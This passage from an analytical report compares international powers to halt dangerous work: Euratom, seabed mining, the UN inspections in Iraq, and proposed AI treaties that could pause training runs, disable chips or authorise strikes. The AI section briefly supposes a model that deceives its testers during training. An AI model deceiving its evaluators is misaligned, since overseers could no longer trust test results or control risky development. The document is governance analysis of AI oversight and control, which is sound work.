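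That was a questionable use of the rule, which is meant for incidents caused by a contractor's own activities. An official who can issue a stop order alone, on the basis of a loosely defined threat, may use it against people complaining about a project, so the treaty should state whom the order can bind.

### The cases by the five features

| Feature | British proposal, 1954 | Euratom urgent inspection | Euratom administration | Seabed Secretary-General | Seabed Council |
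|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Inspector in the plant | European Commission | Commission, with administrators the state accepts | Secretary-General | 36 member states, by vote |
| Evidence needed | Inspector's view that work breaks the limits | Danger in delay | An established breach | Incident that causes or threatens serious harm | Need to prevent serious harm |
| How long it lasts | Not settled | Until the inspection is done | Up to four months | Up to 90 days | No clear limit since 1994 |
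| Who reviews it | Appeal body not named | President of the Court | Court of Justice | The Council | Seabed Disputes Chamber, on limited grounds |
| If the reviewer does not decide | Work stays stopped | Access goes ahead | Appeal keeps the sanction suspended | Measures lapse | Order stands |

The Seabed Council is the only body in the table with both a working power to stop dangerous work and a rule that keeps the work stopped until the reviewer decides. However, it must first get enough votes to order a stop. Lloyd's proposal had the strongest combination of the two, but it never took effect.

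### Why governments accepted these powers

Euratom's powers were easier to accept because the six founding members already shared a court that could overrule the Commission, and the company at Lingen soon used it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber has a smaller role. It can decide whether the Authority has broken the convention or a contract, but Article 189 forbids it to replace the Authority's judgement with its own. The countries that planned to mine protected themselves mainly through the voting rules. Governments can evidently accept stop orders without a strong court if they can prevent the orders from being issued, although that ability largely defeats the purpose of having them.

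It also helped that the orders were aimed at businesses. A fuel company with about 200 employees and regular shipments to its American parent had good reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. A mining contractor that ignored an order could lose its contract. A mistaken order mostly costs a business money, which can be repaid. Lloyd proposed compensation for factories as well, but no payment would have satisfied a government that had fallen behind its rival in an arms race because of an inspector's mistake.

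Above all, these powers do not cover the weapons of major states. Article 84 of the Euratom treaty bars safeguards on material that a member is using for defence. France could therefore join Euratom, test its first bomb in 1960, and build an arsenal without the Commission having any say. Britain had the same exemption when it joined. The European record is thus a poor guide to how a government would respond if an international official ordered it to close a weapons plant. Inspectors in Iraq did gain the power to freeze suspected weapons sites, but the Security Council imposed it on a country that had lost a war.

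A commercial project can also become a strategic one. The United States never joined the seabed convention, which hardly mattered for years because nobody was mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, citing the country's need for critical minerals. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, whose affiliates hold contracts with the Authority, applied for one. A ship working under an American permit would have no contract for the Authority to suspend, and its operator would have a great power's support if it ignored an emergency order.

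## Inspectors' powers on the spot in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq more power over a state's weapons plants than any treaty has given a monitoring agency. It began granting these powers in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. By November 2002 inspectors could enter any building, destroy banned weapons and halt all traffic around a site. Iraq obeyed them mostly when it expected to be attacked for refusing. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 even though Iraq was then destroying missiles on the inspectors' orders.

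### Four resolutions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear bomb. The Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile work and left the nuclear work to the IAEA.

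| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 687, 3 April 1991 | 12–1–2 | Inspection of any site the inspectors chose; removal or destruction of banned weapons, materials and factories |
| 707, 15 August 1991 | 15–0–0 | Immediate access to records and vehicles as well as buildings; inspection flights; a halt to nearly all nuclear work |
| 1284, 17 December 1999 | 11–0–4 | A new inspection body with the same access; a way to suspend sanctions |
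| 1441, 8 November 2002 | 15–0–0 | Presidential palaces on the same terms as other sites; private interviews; freezing sites; closing plants |

Apart from exceptions the Security Council allowed, the embargo on Iraqi exports was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The United States could therefore keep it in place with a veto, even if every other member thought Iraq had done enough.

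The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* (1991) condemned Iraq for breaking these terms and demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". The Council itself also ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activities, except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry, until the Council decided that Iraq was complying in full.

Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). If Iraq co-operated, the Council would suspend the embargo for 120 days at a time. If the head of either inspection agency then reported that Iraq had stopped co-operating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council voted otherwise. This reversed vote, which was never used, resembled the later one for Iran, except that an inspector rather than a government would have triggered it. The Acronym Institute reported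 that China, France and Russia abstained on the resolution and that Iraq rejected it.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) gave inspectors the power to freeze a site. Under paragraph 7, they could declare exclusion zones in which Iraq had to suspend ground and air movement "so that nothing is changed in or taken out of a site". They could also destroy prohibited items "at their sole discretion" and impound or close any plant or equipment that produced them.

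The freeze was very strong when judged by the five features of an interim stop order. The inspectors gave the order and needed no particular evidence. The text set no time limit and named no reviewer, so the order would have stayed in force if the Council deadlocked. But the freeze served to protect evidence, not to punish anybody. It also depended on Iraqi soldiers and police to stop the traffic, because the UN guards were only there to protect the inspectors' premises. If Iraq refused, the inspectors had to report at once to the Council, which had to meet immediately.

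### Four days in a car park, 1991

In September 1991 an IAEA team led by David Kay found many documents in Baghdad about Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of them back. The inspectors refused to surrender a second set, and Iraq would not let them leave with it, so they spent four days in the building's car park.

The inspectors themselves decided to keep the papers. On 24 September the Council's president backed them, stating that UNSCOM alone could judge which documents, sites and materials were open to inspection. According to a chronology on the United Nations' *UNSCOM* website, Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the president threatened enforcement action in a further statement. Such statements need the agreement of all the Council's members, and coalition aircraft had been bombing Baghdad only seven months earlier.

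The Council got much less in June 1996, when it made demands without a credible threat. According to the United Nations, the Council demanded immediate access to all sites on 12 June, and Iraq turned away another inspection team the next day. The Council condemned the refusal and asked UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to go to Baghdad. He then told his inspectors to follow special procedures at sites that Iraq called sensitive, so Iraq got better terms after defying a binding demand.

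### The withdrawal of December 1998

Iraq suspended inspections in August 1998 and broke off all dealings with UNSCOM on 31 October. The Council condemned both steps unanimously. Iraq gave way only on 14 November, when American and British air strikes were about to begin, and inspectors were back at work within four days.

Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, reported on the results on 15 December. Iraq had co-operated with most monitoring visits, according to Butler's *The Iraq Crisis* (1998). But UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of documents, and Iraq had provided papers for only one, 64 pages that did not seem to contain what UNSCOM wanted. Inspectors had also failed to get satisfactory access to a Ba'ath Party headquarters where, Butler wrote, there was solid evidence of banned material. He concluded that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work.

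The IAEA reported the same day that Iraq had given it the co-operation it needed. Iraq's delegate told the Council that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections, according to the United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted* (1998). That proportion is weak evidence of co-operation, since a state with something to hide can open 295 buildings and close five. Equally, refusing inspectors entry to the party headquarters did not prove that it contained weapons.

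The bombing started before the Council could consider the reports. Washington and London had ordered the attack on 13 December, two days before Butler reported, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. On the night of the 15th, the acting American ambassador to the UN advised Butler to withdraw his staff. The United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998) records that Butler gave the order and informed Secretary-General Kofi Annan without consulting him. He gave reporters a different reason, saying the inspectors "are not able to do their work adequately and therefore I removed them" (Inter Press Service, 1998).

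Iraq let the inspectors leave. The American and British bombing began while the Security Council was meeting to consider the reports, and it lasted 70 hours. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1998) lists the views of the fourteen members who spoke that night, only five of whom supported the attack. A proposal to authorise it would have fallen short of the nine votes needed, even without a veto.

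The strikes were also a poor substitute for inspection. American planners did not target many suspected chemical and biological plants. The defense secretary explained that some buildings had civilian work on one floor and banned work on another. Inspectors could close a single floor of such a building, which a cruise missile could not do. After the strikes, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and the UN carried out no weapons inspections under these resolutions for almost four years.

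### Seventy-two missiles in seventeen days

UNMOVIC began work in Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA when North Korea refused its special inspection. Iraq declared its Al Samoud 2 missile and admitted that several test flights had gone further than 150 kilometres. Blix convened a panel of foreign experts in February 2003, and UNMOVIC then ruled the missile prohibited, according to the United Nations (2003). On 21 February he ordered Iraq in a letter to start destroying the missiles by 1 March, along with their warheads, launchers and components.

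Blix did not need a vote for this, and Iraq had no court to appeal to. He told the Council on 7 March, in a speech reproduced by Al-Bab, that Iraqi officials had first tried to persuade him that the missile fell within the permitted range. They still met the deadline. The running totals come from Dawn, its later report *Six more missiles destroyed* (2003), and two IAEA (2003) updates.

| Date in March 2003 | Missiles destroyed since 1 March | Average per day since the previous total |
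|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 40 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 55 | 5.0 |
| 17 | 72 | 2.8 |

UNMOVIC counted 25 missiles and six launchers still to destroy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Iraq had destroyed about three quarters of the missiles and, at its average pace, would have needed roughly six more days to finish. The work slowed in the last week, perhaps because Iraqi leaders no longer thought it would prevent a war, but Iraq kept destroying missiles it could have fired at the invading forces.

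Blix withdrew his international staff on 18 March, and the attack began the next day (Blix, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003).

### Why Iraq obeyed

The wording of the inspectors' powers explains little of the change in Iraq's compliance. Iraq had been required to give unrestricted access since August 1991. It gave way that September, refused in 1996, gave way again in November 1998 and mostly complied in 2003. The threat of force changed far more than the wording did. By March 2003 more than 200,000 American and British troops were in the region, and some Council members argued that only their presence had produced any disarmament. Blix was more cautious but also spoke of an Iraqi attitude "induced by continued outside pressure", according to the United Nations.

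A threat of this kind is expensive and hard to keep up. The troops could not wait in the desert for years, but an inspection system has to last that long. The bombing of 1998, which carried out the threat, also ended the inspections that the threat was supposed to protect.

The embargo was easier to maintain, but the United States weakened it as an incentive. Resolution 687 tied the end of the export ban to disarmament. CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018) notes that in December 1993 the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, said Iraq's compliance with other resolutions had to be considered too. When President Clinton announced the strikes of 1998, he said the best way to end the Iraqi threat was a new Iraqi government. Saddam Hussein could reasonably conclude that the embargo would continue even after he disarmed, and in that case he had less reason to open his files.

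Defeat made Iraq more willing to sign, and it also made inspection harder to escape. North Korea could leave the IAEA when the agency penalised it, but Iraq had accepted inspection as a condition of a ceasefire and could not cancel a Security Council decision by withdrawing from a treaty. A friendly permanent member could not easily end the inspectors' powers either. Like the sanctions on North Korea, they had no expiry date, so the United States or Britain could veto any attempt to end them.

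### Who could decide on war

Every permanent member voted for Resolution 1441, but they did not agree on what would happen if Iraq failed to comply. Under paragraphs 4, 11 and 12, inspectors were to report failures to the Council, which would meet "to consider the situation". Paragraph 13 recalled the Council's warnings of "serious consequences". According to the United Nations, the American delegate said on the day of the vote that the text did not constrain a member from acting to enforce UN resolutions.

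The United States and Britain argued that the Council had already authorised force in 1990, that Resolution 687 had only suspended this authority, and that Iraq's breach revived it. France, Russia and China held that only the Council could decide what a breach in 2003 permitted. The text of Resolution 1441 fits the second reading better, because it sends each failure back to the Council "for assessment". But it does not expressly require another vote before anyone acts, and this omission probably made the unanimous vote possible.

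In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution. France said it would veto one, and the sponsors had not secured the nine votes it needed. They gave up on 17 March without a vote, and the invasion went ahead. Blix could order Iraq to destroy a missile at his sole discretion, but nobody in the UN system, including him, could order two permanent members of the Security Council to suspend an attack.

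### Spies among the inspectors

UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, aerial photographs and equipment for listening to Iraqi communications. On 6 January 1999 The Washington Post reported that Annan had convincing evidence that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. His spokesman replied that Annan had "only rumours", according to Disarmament Diplomacy. American officials soon told reporters that American spies had worked under cover in the inspection teams.

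Some overlap between inspection and spying was hard to avoid, because the security services that hid Iraq's weapons records also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who traced how these services moved documents also learned how they moved the president. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of these services. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, usually as an excuse to keep them out, and the disclosures made the accusation much harder to dismiss. They also gave Russia, China and France a respectable reason to want UNSCOM replaced.

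Under Resolution 1284, UNMOVIC's staff were international civil servants, who could not take instructions from their governments. Blix accepted tips from intelligence services but would not trade information for them, and he must have received less help as a result. This policy did not stop the war, but in 2003 Iraq had a weaker case for calling an inspection espionage.

### What Iraq had left

The occupying powers sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. It was led first by David Kay, who had been in the 1991 car park standoff, and then by Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman. Duelfer reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. He also reported that it had given up its biological programme by about 1996, when UNSCOM had the main factory, Al Hakam, demolished.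 The team found a few old chemical shells but no stockpile. It concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

The inspectors had therefore achieved far more than most governments believed at the time. They could not prove it, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, against the Council's orders, and then could not or would not produce the records. The power to freeze buildings and close factories is of little use when records are missing. In March 2003 Blix told the Council that the remaining checks would take months rather than years. In June he reported that, apart from the Al Samoud 2, UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed programmes of weapons of mass destruction, but added that this did not necessarily mean that no such weapons existed.

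## Who could halt a training run under proposed AI treaties

At the end of 2026, no international official can order an AI developer to stop a training run, but several draft treaties would create that power. The two most detailed come from the same American institute, and they differ over whether the United States and China could each cancel an order to stop. Hans Blix held a similar power over Iraq's weapons in March 2003, when he could order the country to destroy a missile without a vote.

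### Powers that exist at the end of 2026

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which released its first global assessment in Geneva in July 2026, reports on the technology but does not inspect anyone's work. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains that no multilateral body has either technical staff who can examine a laboratory or an arrangement for evaluating training runs. British and American government institutes test some models before release, but only with the developers' agreement.

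Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

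These powers control access to the European market. The Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a company in California could finish a training run and not offer the result in Europe. Few large companies would want to give up European customers, though, and some people hope to use the same pressure more widely. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would join the EU in admitting only models that had passed safety tests and independent audits.

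The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Either government could use the channel to warn the other, but not to stop work in the other's country. A few days later, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In what appears to be its text, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company promises to set up internal controls, give a team the authority to run them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke such a public promise. The Cato Institute adds that the document leaves unclear when the government may intervene and what tools it may use.

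The American government had already shown in June that it could take a model offline overnight. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June.

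This was fast, but it was a poor model for an interim stop order. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Rasser found it unclear whether Anthropic had a proper chance to contest the decision. He wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers set out in law. The order also blocked the use of finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Other countries had no say in it, even though their citizens lost access too.

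A treaty lacks the support it would need in Washington. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to binding AI rules and mentions a treaty with China only as something the United States might one day want. The president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats hold 56 of its 100 seats, so even a president who wanted a treaty would need at least 11 votes from outside the party.

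### Two drafts from one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its researchers, who think such a system would probably kill everyone, have published two draft treaties.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters acknowledge that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a revised text with a longer commentary. Most of the articles match, but the two drafts put different governments in charge.

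The web draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a Director-General and technical staff who answer to a council of 15 states. Like the UN Security Council, this council would consist of the five permanent members and ten elected states, but no member would have a veto. Most decisions would require a simple majority.

The November agreement also has a Director-General and a technical body, but its council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision the council took on its own initiative, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can act faster.

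The IAEA's Board of Governors decides by majority, so it could refer Iran to the Security Council over Russian and Chinese opposition. The council in the November agreement could not take any such step against China or the United States, so the agreement is misleading when it compares its council to the Board.

### How large a run may be

Both drafts regulate training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

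| Size of the training run | Web draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency must receive a report first and may refuse | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. The treaty would therefore hardly affect hobbyists, and a small group with unmonitored chips would need a long time to break it.

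The ban is strict by industry standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted computation, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI would forbid training. The drafters set their limit low because algorithms improve each year, so the same computation produces a more capable model. They call their figures guesses, and under both drafts the agency could change them.

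A limit based on computation also makes a breach easier to prove. Both texts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could establish that ability from a half-finished model. But Article II says that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an inspector would only have to show how much computation the developer had used. The American consultants of 1946 similarly proposed that finding a national separation plant should be enough to prove a violation.

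The presumption could apply to people who meant no harm. A weather office or a drug company that misjudged the size of its run would be in the same legal position as a government secretly building a superintelligence. The drafts allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the developer would have to get one before starting the run.

### A pause without a veto

Under the web draft, before starting a training run in the monitored range, a developer must show the agency its training code, estimate the computation and give agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the developer may begin. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, and it can do so as often as it likes. A government may appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delay.

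Once the run has started, the agency may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Staff can test these before training ends. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers training safe to continue.

The agency could issue an interim stop order without finding a breach, even if the developer had followed every rule. The order would have no expiry date, so the run would stay paused if the council were divided. Any great power that wanted to restart it would need other governments' votes.

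Article IV gives the agency, the ISIA, the power to order a pause but does not specify whether the Director-General can use it alone or the council has to vote. The same article requires a two-thirds council vote for exemptions but mentions no vote for a pause, so the staff could probably order one by themselves. If the council had to meet first, ordering a pause would take much longer.

On training, the draft allows appeals only over delays before a run begins. A company whose run the agency had paused would have to persuade its government to raise the matter with the council, which oversees the staff and can dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. No court would hear the case, and nobody has promised compensation. In 1954, by contrast, Selwyn Lloyd offered factory owners both an appeal and possible compensation. Under the draft, nervous agency staff could keep a harmless project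 paused for years, and they would have little reason to risk letting it resume.

### Two signatures to start, one veto to resume

The November agreement makes it much harder to begin a monitored run. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the training site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and give written permission. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. If the two sides disagree, the run does not begin, and Article IV gives the developer no right to appeal.

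The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) can then pause the run on the same grounds as the agency in the web draft. But each council member "has veto power over decisions by the CTB". According to the drafters' commentary, the staff can act rapidly, and council members can veto their decisions afterwards. A pause would therefore take effect at once, and either the United States or China could cancel it.

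Suppose a Chinese laboratory has permission for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 100 H100 chips, which would take about two months. Halfway through, the technical body tests a checkpoint, finds that the model deceives its testers, and orders a pause. China would have one vote in fifteen under the web draft, but under the November agreement it could veto the pause and let the laboratory continue. The American inspector could have prevented the run a month earlier by refusing to sign, but the text does not give inspectors a right to withdraw approval once the run has begun.

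The Americans might be able to get around China's veto in the technical body. Because either inspector can require modifications, the American inspector could approve the first tenth of the run and insist on a new signature for each further tenth. A refusal to sign would then stop the work without any decision by the technical body for China to veto. The drafters do not discuss this use of the clause, and China would probably call it an abuse unless the Americans had announced it in advance.

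The French government, by contrast, would have no vote on the initial council, so it would have to ask the United States or China to cancel a pause at a French laboratory. The technical body would have strong interim power over every country except those two. Smaller states might reasonably resent this, because American inspectors could refuse permission for a French commercial model that competed with an American one.

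The two governments would also have to agree on the budget and on the Director-General, who would serve a four-year term. If they could not, the technical body might lack money or a head when it needed to issue an order, much as the Iran sanctions committee lacked a chair.

### Three other ways to stop the machines

The pause clauses apply to declared runs in the monitored range. Both drafts also give the agency powers over the chips. Under Article VII, if inspectors cannot be confident that chips are not being used for forbidden work, the operator must power them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off.

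The power to keep an operator's machines off until someone finds a way to check them may be the strongest stop power in either draft, because it does not depend on suspicion. In Iraq, inspectors who could not account for missing weapons had to keep looking while governments argued over what the gap meant. Here, those who wanted the chips running would have to work out how to check them, and they would have a strong financial reason to try. But in the November agreement the technical body makes the decision, so an American or Chinese veto could also block it.

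Military data centres would test the rule. Article VII lets the agency use different methods for sites that are sensitive for national security, and Scher and colleagues expect foreign inspectors to have less physical access to them. Article VII is still stricter than the Euratom treaty, which exempts defence material altogether. But a military could argue that its data centre was too secret for ordinary inspection and too important to switch off, and under the November agreement its government might have a veto to support that argument.

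The agency could also have inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a company could keep serving its customers but could not train anything large. This would cost the company much less than a shutdown, so a government might accept it more readily.

The third power belongs to the Director-General, who can lower the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. Lowering the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, for example, would outlaw every run between the two figures. Neither draft specifies whether a lower limit would apply to runs already under way, but the emergency power would be of little use if it did not.

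The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the web draft, the council would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. In the November agreement, the United States or China could let the change lapse by withholding consent. The seabed Secretary-General's 90-day measures have the same weakness.

Scher and colleagues also list chips that the council could disable remotely as a possible verification method. An operator could not defy an order to halt by leaving such chips running. But the drafters cite an estimate that chips secure enough to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. The council would also have to agree before disabling any chips, so China and the United States could each block the disabling of their own.

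### Getting into a suspected data centre

Most of these powers are useful only against sites that inspectors know about. For other sites, both drafts provide for challenge inspections, which any member can request. The agency's analysts can also bring a suspicious site to the council's attention. Informants may report in secret and receive asylum, so a government would not always have to reveal its own intelligence to start a case.

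The council then has to approve the inspection. The web draft requires a majority, which is eight of the council's 15 members. An accused state with a seat would keep its vote, so it could block the inspection if seven other members voted no or abstained. The November agreement requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They kept the request for an inspection and the right to visit undeclared sites, but not the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. On this point the November agreement is also weaker than the Soviet plan of 1947, which would have let a majority send inspectors.

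The draft treaty relies on national intelligence to compensate for a veto over inspection. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and each country runs its own effort to check the other. An American satellite can photograph a power station without Chinese permission, but it cannot show which program the chips are running, so a veto would still protect the most important information.

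If the council approves, the host government must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, inspectors may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Exit searches made sense for missiles and chemical drums, but someone could send a finished model out over a cable. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, although the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable people ready. A country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

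The timetable is tight for a small secret site. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. They think intelligence services could probably find 10,000 chips but are unsure about 1,000. A government that first asked for an explanation could wait up to five days for an answer, and getting access would take another day. Even if somebody noticed the site on the first day, the council would then have about six days to decide. A government could save time by going straight to the council, but neither draft sets a deadline for the council's vote.

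### From a breach to an air strike

A state that suspects another of cheating can ask it to explain. The accused state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council may investigate and decide whether a violation occurred. It can then demand more monitoring, restrict the state's AI work, require it to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

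In the web draft, a majority decides whether a state is in breach and how to respond, so a great power could be outvoted. In the November agreement, the United States and China must both agree, so neither could be found in breach against its will unless the council had expanded and its members had also changed the voting rule. China could also shield an ally from the council, much as Russia protected Syria.

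Article XII lets an individual government act without the council if it has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The government may take necessary and proportionate measures, including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Under the article, force is a last resort, and except in an emergency, governments should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

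This lets national armed forces act first and argue later, as Lloyd wanted inspectors to do. That authority is far more dangerous in military hands, because nobody can undo the deaths caused by a mistaken air strike, whereas a manager can restart a machine that an inspector switched off by mistake. The November agreement's review is also weak, because the United States could refuse to join a finding that an American attack had been unnecessary.

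Under the article, a government could bomb a data centre on credible evidence of a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the treaty would presume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. The requirement of proportionality should protect a drug company that carelessly exceeded the limit, but the government holding the evidence would be the first to judge whether an attack was proportionate.

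The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and claim that the speed of the threat may justify acting before an armed attack. Members could promise each other not to complain about a strike, but a country outside the treaty would not have made that promise and could, with good reason, call the strike an act of war.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents. Both show that governments will use force over weapons programmes, but monitoring suffered after each attack. Iraq kept UN inspectors out for almost four years, and the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

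The drafters make the threat explicit to deter cheating. A small country would probably take it seriously. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war, even if they had signed a promise not to retaliate. If China refused to pause a training run, the United States would therefore have a right under the November agreement that it would be very reluctant to use.

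### Leaving without the chips

North Korea left the IAEA when the agency penalised it and later announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Both MIRI drafts try to make leaving less useful. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula common in arms-control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

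During that year, the departing state must prove that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either destroy its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or send them abroad to a place the agency or council approves. Other states may still use force against it if it later tries to build superintelligence, so leaving the treaty would not make its training programme legal.

A state determined to cheat would probably not dismantle its data centres during its last year as a member. It could stop co-operating on the first day of that year, and the other members would have to resort to sanctions or force. The withdrawal clause would still give them early warning, because a government that kept its chips after giving notice would be openly breaking the treaty. Eleven months might then remain before its withdrawal took effect, though it could do a great deal of training in that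 time.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large data centres, or manufacturers could build chips that stopped working unless several governments regularly renewed their licence. The second idea resembles the reversed vote on Iran, because a refusal to renew would stop the machines and no majority could overrule it.

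Under either option, neither government could protect its own training run by vetoing a pause, because the other could halt the run without a joint decision. But each would have to trust its rival with a switch that could disable software used by its hospitals or army, perhaps during an unrelated crisis. The drafters were probably right that governments would find this even harder to accept than inspectors.

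### A ban first, an agency later

Older proposals left more undecided. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would ban AI development above a global cap on computation. It also called for emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would negotiate the agency to enforce the treaty afterwards, so the ban would take effect before they had decided who could order a training run to stop.

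The Soviet Union asked for the same sequence in 1946 and 1947, with a ban first and a control treaty later. Under the AI proposal, a leading developer would have to stop before learning who would check on other developers, and its government would probably object, as the United States did to the Soviet plan. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI proposal, unlike the Soviet one, did not ask one country to destroy an arsenal that its rivals lacked.

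In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal is much closer to Lloyd's than to Gromyko's, because the people who examine the work could also stop it.

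The network would have an advantage over a new agency because several countries already have such institutes with technical staff. But governments fund these institutes and could pressure them to be lenient with a national champion. The treaty would work best if institutes from other countries could order a pause without the home institute's agreement.

Some proposals draw on the example of older agencies. Accascina cites the IAEA, whose inspectors work inside nuclear plants, as evidence that the United Nations can operate at a dangerous industry's sites. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, argue that the world has governed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

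An AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Health Organization (WHO) could not order a halt to a training run unless it were given that additional power. The IAEA can inspect, report and withdraw its help, and the WHO can declare an emergency and issue recommendations that governments are free to ignore.

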